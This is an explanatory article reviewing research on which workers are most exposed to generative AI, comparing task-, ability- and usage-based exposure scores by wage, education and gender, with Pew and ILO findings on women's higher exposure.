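# Who is most exposed to generative AI: findings by wage, education and gender

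## What exposure means and whom earlier automation studies put at risk

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or sound. The best-known kind, the large language model (LLM), works with text and code and runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, economists have tried to establish whose work generative AI could change. Most start from a score called exposure, which measures how far AI could do, or help with, a job's tasks. Higher-paid and college-educated workers mostly score higher. Studies by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the labour agency of the United Nations, also find women more exposed than men.

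Earlier research on automation placed the risk mainly on lower-paid workers, and on clerks and factory hands nearer the middle of the pay scale. Studies of generative AI partly reverse that pattern, but the older and newer studies scored different technologies and often asked different questions. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) defines exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact and leaves open whether AI would help the workers concerned or displace them, so exposure is not a forecast of job loss.

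### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists in this field treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, trace this idea to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* by Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003). A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, reconciles accounts, chases late payers and explains the figures to the owner. Software may be good at entering invoices but useless at chasing late payers, so whether AI can "do bookkeeping" depends on the task.

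Researchers usually take the list of tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The edition that Eloundou and colleagues used has 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Each task is a short statement of something the worker does, such as "Cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons" for gambling cage workers. O*NET also includes ratings of how important each task is to the job, and descriptions of the abilities and knowledge the job requires.

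The simplest exposure score is the share of an occupation's tasks on this list that raters judge AI could do or speed up. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks and raters pick four, its exposure is 40%. Some researchers weight the tasks by importance, and others, such as Felten, Raj and Seamans, start from O*NET's abilities instead of its tasks, but the approach is much the same.

A count of exposed tasks usually combines automation and augmentation, so a task can get the same mark in either case. Automation means that AI does a task in place of a worker, as when a chatbot answers a customer on its own. Augmentation means that AI helps a worker do the task faster or better, as when it drafts a reply for a human agent to correct and send.

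### From time saved to workers needed

Both automation and augmentation can either raise or lower employment, depending partly on how demand responds. Imagine a translation bureau with ten translators, each working 40 hours a week. Each document takes an hour, so the bureau produces 400 a week. An AI tool then cuts the time per document by 20%, to 48 minutes. If customers still want 400 documents, the work takes 320 hours and the bureau needs only eight translators. But each document now costs less to produce, so the bureau may lower its price and attract more orders. If orders rise to 500, the work takes 400 hours and all ten translators stay. If orders rise to 600, the work takes 480 hours and the bureau needs twelve.

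The three cases have the same time saving and the same exposure score, but they differ in how strongly customers respond to a lower price. The calculation assumes that wages are the bureau's only cost and that it passes the whole saving on to customers. If the time per document falls to a fraction *t* of its old level and demand has a constant price elasticity *e* (orders vary with price to the power −*e*), the number of translators changes by a factor of *t*^(1−*e*). With *t* at 0.8, a bureau that had ten translators needs about 8.9 if the elasticity is 0.5 and 12.5 if it is 2. Employment falls when the elasticity is below one and rises when it is above one. The result is the same whether the twelve minutes are saved through automation (the tool does all the formatting) or augmentation (the translator types less).

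The bureau's translators have, in effect, one task, but real jobs have many, and it matters how exposure to AI is spread across them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) is working paper 33509 of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation. It models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, any of which software may come to do more cheaply. In the model, two statistics summarise the effect on demand for the job within a firm: the average exposure of its tasks and the dispersion of exposure around that average.

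Two jobs can have the same average exposure but different prospects. For example, software might improve by 25 units at each of one job's four tasks, and by 100 units at one of another job's four tasks but not at all at the other three. Average exposure is 25 in both. The first case resembles a customer-service chatbot that can do much of nearly every task an agent has, leaving the agent little other work to move to. The second resembles a system that files expense reports, so the worker can spend that time on tasks that still need a person. In the model, higher average exposure generally lowers demand for a job, while more uneven exposure across tasks, for a given average, raises it. The second result requires that tasks complement one another and that workers can shift their time between them.

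To test this, Hampole and colleagues searched about 58 million LinkedIn profiles linked to publicly traded companies for descriptions of AI in use. They extracted roughly a million uses and matched them to O*NET tasks by similarity of wording. Because firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and faster-growing, the team used hiring links between firms to isolate adoption that came from the supply of AI-skilled recruits. In their preferred estimate, a one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14%, while a one-standard-deviation rise in the dispersion of exposure increased that share by about 8%. Consistent with this, employers asked less often in job advertisements for skills tied to the exposed tasks.

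Those changes in shares are within firms. Across total employment, the most exposed jobs gained a slight share because the firms that adopted AI grew. Food preparation and serving jobs, which have very little exposure, lost share because their employers made little use of AI and grew more slowly. The data end in 2023, so they mostly describe AI that predates generative AI. The team also assumed, rather than observed, that AI would substitute for labour in a task if its use resembled that task.

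### Routine work, robots and the lower-paid

The older literature began with the narrower question of what a computer can do. Autor and colleagues answered that it can follow explicit rules. They called a task "routine" if a programmer could write down every step, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line or doing a bookkeeper's calculations. They called a task "non-routine" if people could do it without being able to state the rules, such as solving a new problem or persuading a client. They argued that cheap computers would replace workers in routine tasks and make workers in non-routine problem-solving and communication more productive, much as a quick bibliographic search improves a lawyer's research.

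US data for 1960 to 1998 bore this out. From the 1970s on, labour moved out of routine tasks and into non-routine analytic and interactive ones, fastest in the industries that computerised fastest. The model accounted for 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. The change hurt clerks and operatives and mostly benefited graduates. But the boundary between routine and non-routine tasks depended on programs needing explicit instructions. LLMs can now decipher the handwriting on a cheque and form a persuasive argument, both of which Autor and colleagues listed in 2003 among the things computers did badly or not at all.

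Computerisation also shows that initial exposure can be a poor predictor of who ends up worse off. Women were at first more exposed to routine work than men, but computers helped narrow the gender wage gap. According to research summarised in *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality* (Gardberg, Heyman and colleagues, 2026), the returns to routine tasks fell, demand for analytical and interactive work rose, and women benefited from the higher reward for cognitive skills. Women were also more likely than men to move into high-skill, high-wage occupations. The same review reports that industrial robots had mixed effects on the gap, varying by country and industry.

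The most famous estimate in this literature came a decade after the work on routine tasks. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013; journal version 2017) estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, meaning that it was in occupations that could potentially be automated within "perhaps a decade or two". They believed that machine learning had already extended automation well beyond routine work, and that three bottlenecks remained: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

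Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand, giving a 1 to those they thought computer-controlled equipment could perform in full and a 0 to the rest. They then described each occupation by nine O*NET variables that represented the bottlenecks to automation, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical classifier on these labels and variables and used it to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the dataset. They counted anything above 0.7 as high risk. This group included cashiers, telemarketers, and most workers in transport, logistics, office support and production. Managers, teachers, health professionals, engineers and scientists mostly scored low. Lawyers also scored low, but paralegals scored high. Wages and education both had a strong negative relationship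 with risk. Frey and Osborne pointed out that technology had recently reduced middle-income jobs, whereas they expected the next wave to affect mainly low-skill, low-wage work.

This wage gradient rests partly on the researchers' own judgement. The classifier reproduced their hand labels well, scoring nearly 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but that score measures agreement with the labels, not with anything that had happened to the occupations. The pattern by pay also depends a good deal on the choice of bottlenecks. If creativity, negotiation and persuasion count as things machines cannot do, well-paid professional jobs are very likely to look safe. The 47% figure was not a forecast, as Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Their probabilities also concern the automation of whole occupations, so they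 miss cases where a machine takes some tasks and frees the worker for others.

Studies of industrial robots provide firmer evidence because they measure what happened to employment and pay. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 by how much they relied on industries that were adopting robots. They used robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States to separate the effects of advances in the technology from those of problems specific to the US. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points nationally, and wages by about 0.42%. The job losses were concentrated in routine manual, blue-collar and assembly occupations.

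Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, found that robots raised productivity growth across seventeen countries from 1993 to 2007 without significantly reducing overall employment. They disagree with Acemoglu and Restrepo about overall employment but reach a similar finding about who lost ground, since low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. This is unsurprising because these robots weld, paint, package and move materials, and few people with degrees do that work for a living.

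### The technology behind the score

A robot study and a chatbot study may therefore differ on who is exposed without either being wrong. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), by the economist Michael Webb, applies the same method to robots, software and AI. Webb compared the wording of patents for each technology with the wording of job tasks, and a job scored high if the patents described tasks like those its workers do. He found, two years before ChatGPT's release, that AI exposure was highest among highly educated workers, unlike exposure to robots or software. Patents record what inventors are working on, not what employers install, so the scores are not evidence of actual effects on jobs. The comparison is still a strong test of whether changing the technology alone can reverse the relationship between education and exposure.

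Hampole and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method, using the AI applications that employees described in their profiles. Exposure rose with pay up to about the 90th percentile and then declined. Their data also mostly predate generative AI, so chatbots alone cannot explain the tilt towards better-paid work.

Not every AI score is closely related to pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rated how suitable O*NET's work activities were for machine learning, the broad family of techniques in which a program improves through experience. Crowd workers judged each of 2,069 activities against 23 statements on a five-point scale, and the researchers used these ratings to score 18,156 tasks and 964 occupations. Concierges, mechanical drafters and credit authorisers scored near the top, while massage therapists and archaeologists scored near the bottom. Few if any occupations consisted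 entirely of suitable tasks. Lower-paid occupations tended to score slightly higher, but the correlation between score and wage rank was only −0.14, so pay is a very poor predictor of suitability.

Eloundou and colleagues find that exposure to LLMs is generally higher in better-paid occupations, which they say is contrary to evaluations of machine learning as a whole. The 2018 scores were nearly flat across wages. Averaging may explain some of this. Tasks varied a good deal in suitability, but most occupations mix suitable and unsuitable ones, and half of all occupations scored between 3.40 and 3.50 on the five-point scale. The rubric also matters, because it gave higher scores to tasks with measurable inputs and outputs, which are as easy to find in a concierge's job as in a drafter's, whereas scores for LLMs are higher for reading, writing and coding.

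## Ratings of tasks and abilities: exposure by wage and education

Two studies from 2023 are the main source for the claim that exposure to LLMs rises with pay. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks that make up each job. In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, Felten, Raj and Seamans rated the abilities each job requires. Their results agree more closely on this pattern than on which occupations are exposed. One large record of how people use chatbots shows almost no link with pay.

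### Rating tasks by the time AI could save

Eloundou and colleagues asked whether access to an LLM could cut the time a worker needs for each O*NET task by at least half, with no loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. A task is labeled E0 if it fails this test, E1 if ChatGPT or a similarly plain interface would be enough to halve the time, and E2 if someone would first have to build extra software on top of the model, such as a legal research tool that checks the model's answers against real cases. The team called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and set it high partly because they expected real savings to fall short of the raters' estimates.

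Human raters and an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, applied the rubric separately. The human raters were the researchers and contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models. GPT-4 rated every task, while the humans mostly rated 2,087 broader work activities to which O*NET links the tasks. The researchers then applied the activities' labels to the linked tasks.

The team then calculated three scores for each occupation, where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of its tasks with those labels:

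- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5·E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

A job with ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, has an α of 0.2, a β of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and a ζ of 0.6. The three scores differ only in how much weight they give E2 tasks, which depend on software that nobody has built yet. The share of US workers in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed is about 3% under α, 19% under β and 49% under ζ. Most later work uses β.

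Humans and GPT-4 agreed better on the broad scores than on the narrow one. The correlation between their ratings was 0.65 for ζ and 0.59 for β, but only 0.22 for α. They gave the same answer on whether a task was E1 in 80.8% of cases, but each applied that label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters who each picked 15% of the tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time.

Exposure rises with an occupation's median wage in both sets of ratings, slightly more steeply in GPT-4's. It also rises with the preparation a job requires, which O*NET divides into five levels, called Job Zones, based on education, experience and training.

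| Job Zone | Preparation | Example occupations | Mean β (human raters) | Workers in occupations with β above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 3 months | Dishwashers, floor sanders | 0.06 | 0% |
| 2 | 3–12 months | Customer service representatives, tellers | 0.16 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 1–2 years | Electricians, medical assistants | 0.26 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 2–4 years | Database administrators, graphic designers | 0.47 | 34.5% |
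| 5 | 4 years or more | Pharmacists, lawyers, astronomers | 0.43 | 26.5% |

Exposure peaks in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree and is lower in those that need a master's or more. The skills involved may explain the dip. Eloundou and colleagues compared their exposure scores with the skills that O*NET lists for each job. They found that exposure tended to be higher in jobs that rely on programming and writing, and lower in jobs that rely on science and critical thinking.

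Exposure also tends to rise with education, but less consistently than with wages. Workers with bachelor's, master's and professional degrees are more exposed than those with no formal credentials, but people who attended college without finishing a degree are also highly exposed. The skilled trades are a clear exception to the wage pattern. Occupations that workers enter through an apprenticeship have a median income of about $56,000 and a mean β of only 0.04, while those that need short on-the-job training have a median income of about $33,000 and a mean β of 0.21.

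### Rating abilities instead of tasks

Felten and colleagues never asked whether an LLM could do a particular task. They started from ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation, strategy games and language modelling, and from the 52 human abilities that O*NET uses to describe occupations, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. Crowd workers judged how closely each application was related to each ability. An ability's exposure, *A*, is the sum of its relatedness scores across the applications. An occupation's exposure is a weighted average of *A* over the 52 abilities:

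exposure of occupation *k* = Σⱼ (*A*ⱼ × *L*ⱼₖ × *I*ⱼₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (*L*ⱼₖ × *I*ⱼₖ)

Here *L* is how prevalent ability *j* is in the occupation and *I* is how important it is, both from O*NET. Suppose a job used only two abilities: oral expression, with an exposure of 0.9 and a combined weight of 3, and arm-hand steadiness, with an exposure of 0.1 and a weight of 1. Its score would be (2.7 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.7.

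The team had built this measure before ChatGPT to cover AI in general, and it weighted ten AI applications equally. In 2023 they adapted it to LLMs by counting only language modelling. Telemarketers came first in the new ranking, followed by university teachers of English, foreign languages and history. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries had topped the old one.

They matched 708 occupations to official wage data for 2021, sorted them by exposure into 20 equal groups, and found that average pay rose strongly with exposure. Averaging hides pay differences within each group, so the relationship looks tighter than it would for single occupations. For example, telemarketers earn far less than law professors, who rank only a few places below them in exposure.

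Although the ranking changes at the top, the language-model score correlates at 0.979 with the older general score, which is unsurprising because both average over the same abilities with the same occupational weights. The study therefore adds little evidence that LLMs in particular, rather than AI of any kind, are most relevant to well-paid work. The method also does not test how well LLMs perform. Judges rank 17th because their work draws on abilities that respondents associated with language modelling, whether or not an LLM can weigh evidence well.

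### How far the two studies agree

Eloundou and colleagues compared their ratings with several earlier measures in a regression covering 680 occupations. With wages and the other measures held constant, a 2018 version of the Felten team's general AI score had no significant relationship with the new ratings, whether from humans or from GPT-4. Some of the other measures, such as exposure to robots and the amount of routine manual work, already separate office jobs from manual ones, and the two teams probably agree on that divide. Among office jobs or among manual jobs, the 2018 score does little to predict which ones the new ratings show as more exposed. The studies therefore support each other more on how exposure varies with wage and education than on which occupations are exposed.

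In the same regression, pay had no significant relationship with the human ratings once the other measures were included, and only a modest one with GPT-4's. Better-paid jobs seem to score higher largely because they involve less physical work, which is also why Frey and Osborne's older automation scores tend to be lower for those jobs.

Many low-paid jobs involve little physical work too, and these can score high. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) divided US workers into fifths by the median wage of their occupation and applied GPT-4's 2023 ratings. The share of workers in occupations with a β above 0.5 is 4.7% in the lowest-paid fifth, 33.7% in the second, 25.2% in the middle, 40.8% in the fourth and 34.2% in the highest. On this measure, exposure is much lower in the lowest-paid fifth than in the rest, but it does not rise steadily with pay across the other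 four. The second-lowest fifth, where median wages run from about $30,000 to $38,000, has almost the same share as the highest.

The ratings also depend on people who did not do the jobs they rated. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters knew LLMs well but came from a narrow range of occupations, which could bias their view of unfamiliar work. The raters usually did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for instance, covers both a casino cashier who hands over money in person and an online merchant who works entirely on a computer. GPT-4 saw the occupation, but its answers changed with the wording of the rubric and the order of the prompt. Weighting a job's tasks equally also produced odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

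### What people use chatbots for

Records of actual use are a check on these judgements. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot, from January to September 2024. They matched about 100,000 conversations to O*NET's 332 mid-level work activities, and used another 100,000 that users had rated thumbs up or down to check how well Copilot performed. They gave each occupation an "AI applicability" score. An activity adds to the score only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use, and it adds more if Copilot usually completes the request and can handle at least a moderate share of the work.

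Applicability was only weakly correlated with pay. The correlation, weighted by employment, was 0.07 in the original paper and is 0.13 in the 2026 revision. Applicability differed more clearly by education. In the 2025 version, occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree had an average score of 0.27, compared with 0.19 for those that require less, though the two groups overlapped substantially.

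Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, reached a very different result on pay in *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026). Its measure, "observed exposure", counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues' ratings class it as feasible for an LLM, alone or with added software, and if Claude's work-related traffic includes enough examples of it. Tasks that Claude does alone get full weight, and those where it assists a person get half. An occupation's coverage is the average across its tasks, weighted by the share of working time each takes. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, and data entry keyers have 67%. Some 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, have none.

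The quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure earned 47% more on average than workers with none. They were also more likely to hold a graduate degree (17.4% compared with 4.5%). The pay and education data are from August to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, so they predate any effect of AI on these workers' pay.

The two results differ partly because Tomlinson and colleagues used the whole range of occupations, whereas Anthropic compared the two ends. A large difference between programmers and bartenders can exist even if the relationship is weak among the jobs in between, and it cannot show whether exposure peaks below the top of the pay scale. Claude's users also differ from Copilot's. In one earlier analysis, programming and mathematics made up more than a third of Claude's occupation-related use, a much larger share than for Copilot, and programmers are well paid.

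Microsoft's method may also understate the gradient. It counts an activity toward the score of every occupation that involves it, so when Copilot answers questions well, the score rises for anyone whose job includes giving people information. Passenger attendants came third in the 2025 ranking for this reason, and Tomlinson and colleagues suspected that the evidence didn't fully support that result. But much of the weakness in the correlation is real, because millions of people in sales and office support have fairly low pay and work that consists largely of handling information.

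The weak result must depend partly on the choice of score, not just on counting workers rather than occupations. Mouchel and colleagues also weighted by employment, and the average 2023 rating still rose from 0.18 in the lowest-paid fifth to 0.50 in the highest.

The usage data support the 2023 ratings of occupations fairly well. Microsoft's scores correlate at 0.73 with Eloundou and colleagues' predictions. In Anthropic's earlier data, 97% of Claude use was for tasks rated feasible in those predictions, although GPT-4 had rated only 56% of all tasks feasible. Observed exposure is a less independent check because it is designed to exclude tasks that were not rated feasible.

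Neither company could observe all AI use, and Microsoft could not separate work from leisure, since a request for a recipe might come from a chef or from someone making dinner. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided most of that problem by studying the version of Copilot sold to businesses, where they estimate that 82% to 89% of chat use is for work. Writing, finding information and analysis also dominated their February 2026 sample. That supports the divide between office and physical work but is weak evidence about how exposure varies with pay among office workers.

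### Ratings of newer models

In 2023, human raters judged what GPT-3.5-generation models could do with text and code. Current systems can also browse the web, operate office software and carry out work in many steps. These added capabilities could have flattened the wage gradient by exposing more low-paid work to AI, or steepened it by exposing more professional tasks.

Mouchel and colleagues tested this in November 2026. Seven openly available models rated 18,796 occupation-task pairs, using the same 50% threshold but a rubric written for a present-day AI agent. In the simplest of several versions, the models saw only the rubric and a description of the task and job. In another, they also received recent news and research passages and facts about working conditions, and had to base each rating on the step that took up most of the task's time. A third version adjusted those scores to fit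 recorded use of Claude.

| Fifth of workers by pay | GPT-4 ratings, 2023 | Newer models, rubric only | Newer models with evidence | With evidence, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Middle | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Fourth | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Highest | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

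The gradient appears in every version. The method affects its steepness, and affects the overall level of exposure even more. The share of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 is 52.8% when the models are given only the rubric and 29.9% when they are also given the evidence. The steepest version is also the least neutral, because fitting the scores to Claude's traffic favours the occupations where Claude's users work. In that version, the share of workers above 0.5 peaks in the top fifth, at 38.4%, instead of in the fourth.

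The version fitted to Claude use gives some occupations very different scores from those of 2023. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89.

Most of the changes come from the E2 label. GPT-4 had put 41.4% of tasks in the classes that depend on extra software or image recognition, but the newer models, when given evidence, put 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven newer models also labelled more tasks E1 than GPT-4 did. As a result, whether exposure seems to have grown since 2023 depends on the choice between α, β and ζ. In the version with evidence but no fitting to Claude, the number of workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 rises from 5.5 million to 13.9 million if only E1 counts, but falls from 74.1 million to 48.7 million if E2 counts in full.

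These comparisons change the rubric, the raters and the prompt at once, so they do not isolate the effect of better AI. The seven raters are also small models judging what much larger ones can do, so their ratings may be too cautious, and no outside panel of workers has checked their labels. The news and research passages are mostly about office work, so low scores for physical jobs partly reflect a lack of coverage. The threshold could also be changed. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) had a panel of language models rate British job tasks against a 25% time saving and give a probability for each label instead of choosing one.

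These ratings all give each occupation a single score, although its work can vary by seniority and change over time. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used an LLM to extract and rate the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. Senior positions had higher average exposure than junior or intermediate ones, which fits the pattern of exposure rising with wages. Average exposure also rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered, as employers changed which jobs they advertised and which tasks they listed.

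## Exposure of women and men in the Pew and ILO studies

Women are more likely than men to work in occupations with high exposure scores, both in the United States and in most other countries with data. The Pew Research Center found this pattern in US data that also showed exposure rising with pay, even though women earn less than men on average. Its pay figures for men and women help to explain how both patterns can be true.

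### Pew's ranking of occupations

Pew's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (Kochhar, 2023) rated broad work activities rather than tasks or abilities. It used the 41 activities that O*NET lists for every occupation, such as getting information or handling and moving objects. Pew's staff used their own judgement to label 16 of them as high exposure, 16 as medium and nine as low. When they were unsure, they checked whether most of the detailed tasks within an activity were exposed. They labelled "performing for or working directly with the public" high because it includes answering customers' questions and settling complaints, as well as dancing and auditioning. They labelled "coaching and developing others" low because most of its tasks involve personal contact.

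O*NET rates the importance of each activity to each occupation from one to five. For nannies, high-exposure activities have an average rating of 2.36 and low-exposure ones 3.03. High-exposure activities have an average rating of "important" or above in 77% of occupations, so Pew ranked 873 occupations by the importance of these activities relative to others and called the top quarter "most exposed". It then ranked the occupations by the relative importance of low-exposure activities and called the top quarter "least exposed".

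Pew's cut-off is relative, so a quarter of occupations will always count as most exposed, however capable AI becomes. In 2022 those occupations employed 19% of US workers. Eloundou and colleagues also found that 19% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed, but the match is a coincidence. Their figure would rise if AI could help with more tasks, while Pew's would not necessarily change. Pew considered AI in general, including image recognition, so its ranking is not specific to generative AI.

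Pew found that about 21% of women (14.6 million) and 17% of men (nearly 13 million) worked in the most exposed jobs. The difference by education was much larger: 27% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree did, compared with 12% of those with only a high school diploma and 3% of those without one. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) built on Pew's analysis and also found that women tend to work in more exposed occupations.

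Workers in the most exposed jobs earned an average of $33 an hour, compared with $20 in the least exposed jobs. The figures for men and women differ.

| Exposure of job | All workers | Men | Women | Women's pay as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | $20 | $21 | $18 | 86% |
| Medium | $30 | $31 | $29 | 94% |
| Most | $33 | $39 | $28 | 72% |

In Pew's data, men's pay rises with each level of exposure. Women's pay rises by $11 from the least exposed jobs to the medium group, then falls by $1 in the most exposed jobs.

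The most exposed women and men tend to hold different jobs. Five occupations, mostly administrative, account for 40% of the women in the most exposed group. Men are more spread out, with 28% in their five largest occupations, including 825,000 sales representatives. Pew's averages do not show how much of the $11 pay gap between the most exposed men and women comes from different jobs and how much from unequal pay within the same job.

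Pew also asked 11,004 US adults whether the use of AI in the workplace over the next 20 years would help or hurt them personally. 16% expected more help than harm and 15% more harm than help. Among workers in information and technology, 32% expected more help and 11% more harm, while only 14% of those in hospitality, services and arts expected more help. Optimism tends to go with exposure across industries but not between the sexes, since 22% of men and only 11% of women expected AI to help them more than hurt them. Women were also more often unsure. The survey ran from 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so few respondents can have based their answers on experience with chatbots at work.

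### The ILO's scores for tasks worldwide

The ILO scores occupations in the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08), which lists 436. Many countries report employment by this classification, so researchers can apply the same scores across countries.

*Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, 2023), the first version of the ILO study, used GPT-4 to rate the automation potential of 3,123 tasks. In clerical work, 24% of tasks were highly exposed and another 58% moderately exposed. In the other broad occupational groups, only 1% to 4% of tasks were highly exposed. Jobs open to automation made up 5.5% of employment in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones, and the share for women was more than double that for men. The researchers expected augmentation to be more common than automation.

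GPT-4 was in effect rating its own abilities in that exercise. The 2025 revision by the ILO and Poland's National Research Institute (NASK), *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, started with a survey of workers. The team took a representative sample of 2,861 tasks from the 29,753 in the Polish occupational classification, which describes jobs in more detail than ISCO does. They asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate these tasks and collected 52,558 ratings. International experts reviewed the workers' answers over several rounds of discussion. The team then used the reviewed scores to build an AI assistant that predicted scores for the tasks in ISCO. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks.

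The ILO sorts exposed occupations into four "gradients", from Gradient 1 (low exposure) to Gradient 4 (high exposure). The gradients are meant to separate jobs at high risk of full automation from those that AI is more likely to change task by task. Clerical jobs score highest, although some media, software and finance jobs scored higher in 2025 than before. In its announcement, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* (2025), the ILO stressed that even the Gradient 4 figures describe potential exposure, not actual job losses.

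About a quarter of the world's workers are in one of the four exposure gradients, but only 3.3% are in Gradient 4, the highest. Gradient 4 includes 4.7% of women's employment and 2.4% of men's. In high-income countries, the shares are 9.6% for women and 3.5% for men.

### Shares of occupations and shares of workers

The ILO's March 2026 brief *Gen AI, occupational segregation and gender equality in the world of work* reported that 29% of female-dominated occupations are exposed to generative AI, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones. In the highest exposure categories, the shares are 16% and 3%. These are percentages of job titles and don't directly measure how many people hold those jobs.

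The ILO's percentages are shares of occupations, so they don't measure the share of women in exposed jobs. If three of ten female-dominated occupations are exposed, the figure is 30%, however many women work in each. But if each exposed occupation employs a million women and each of the others 200,000, 68% of the women are in exposed jobs. If those numbers are reversed, only 8% are. The percentages also leave out the many women who work in mixed or male-dominated occupations.

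Some coverage blurred this distinction between occupations and jobs. The website DevelopmentAid (2026), in its version of the ILO's news, put 29% of "women's jobs" at risk, compared with 16% of men's. *Women face higher risks from Gen AI in the workplace*, in the trade publication People Matters (2026), switched from "occupations" to "jobs" partway through. It also reported that the ILO counted 82 female-dominated and 89 male-dominated occupations, and that most of the rest were mixed.

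Of those mixed occupations, 28% are exposed, almost the same as in the female-dominated group. At this low cut-off, male-dominated occupations are the unusual group, because so many of them are in construction, manufacturing and the trades. The difference at the highest exposure level is larger but is based on few occupations, since 16% of 82 is about 13 and 3% of 89 is about three.

Raising the cut-off also widens the gap when the ILO counts workers, as its 2025 figures for Europe and Central Asia show.

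| Study and place | What it counts | Cut-off | Women, or female-dominated | Men, or male-dominated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States | Workers | Top quarter of occupations | 21% | 17% | 1.2 |
| ILO 2025, Europe and Central Asia | Workers | Any gradient | 39% | 26% | 1.5 |
| ILO 2025, Europe and Central Asia | Workers | Gradient 4 | 8.6% | 3.3% | 2.6 |
| ILO 2025, world | Workers | Gradient 4 | 4.7% | 2.4% | 2.0 |
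| ILO 2025, high-income countries | Workers | Gradient 4 | 9.6% | 3.5% | 2.7 |
| ILO 2026 | Occupations | Any exposure | 29% | 16% | 1.8 |
| ILO 2026 | Occupations | Highest categories | 16% | 3% | about 5 |

A low cut-off for exposure includes clerks, programmers, analysts and many other office workers of both sexes. With a high cut-off, the ILO's method counts mostly clerical jobs, and women hold most of these jobs. Pew's ratio of women's exposure to men's is smaller than the ILO's partly because Pew's top quarter includes male-dominated fields such as engineering alongside administrative work.

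### Occupational segregation and clerical work

Pew and the ILO both attribute the gap to occupational segregation, the concentration of women and men in different occupations. With scores like theirs, no other explanation is possible. Each occupation has one score, which applies equally to the women and men who do it, so the gap in average exposure is:

women's exposure − men's exposure = Σⱼ (*f*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ) × *e*ⱼ

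Here *e* is the exposure of occupation *j*, *f* is the share of all employed women who work in it, and *m* is the same share for men. If women and men had the same mix of jobs, every term would be zero. But a woman and a man with the same job title may do different tasks. *Algorithm and Eve*, a policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of a female scientist in an entry-level role and a more experienced male colleague, who would both get the same exposure score.

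The ILO links women's higher exposure to jobs such as secretary, receptionist, payroll clerk and accounting assistant, which include many routine, rule-based tasks. Men dominate some highly exposed occupations too, mainly in computing, including software and web development. Many men have low exposure scores because they work in construction or manual trades.

Exposure to robotics shows the opposite pattern. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) found that it falls from 1.11 standard deviations above average in the occupations with the fewest women to 0.48 below average in those with the most.

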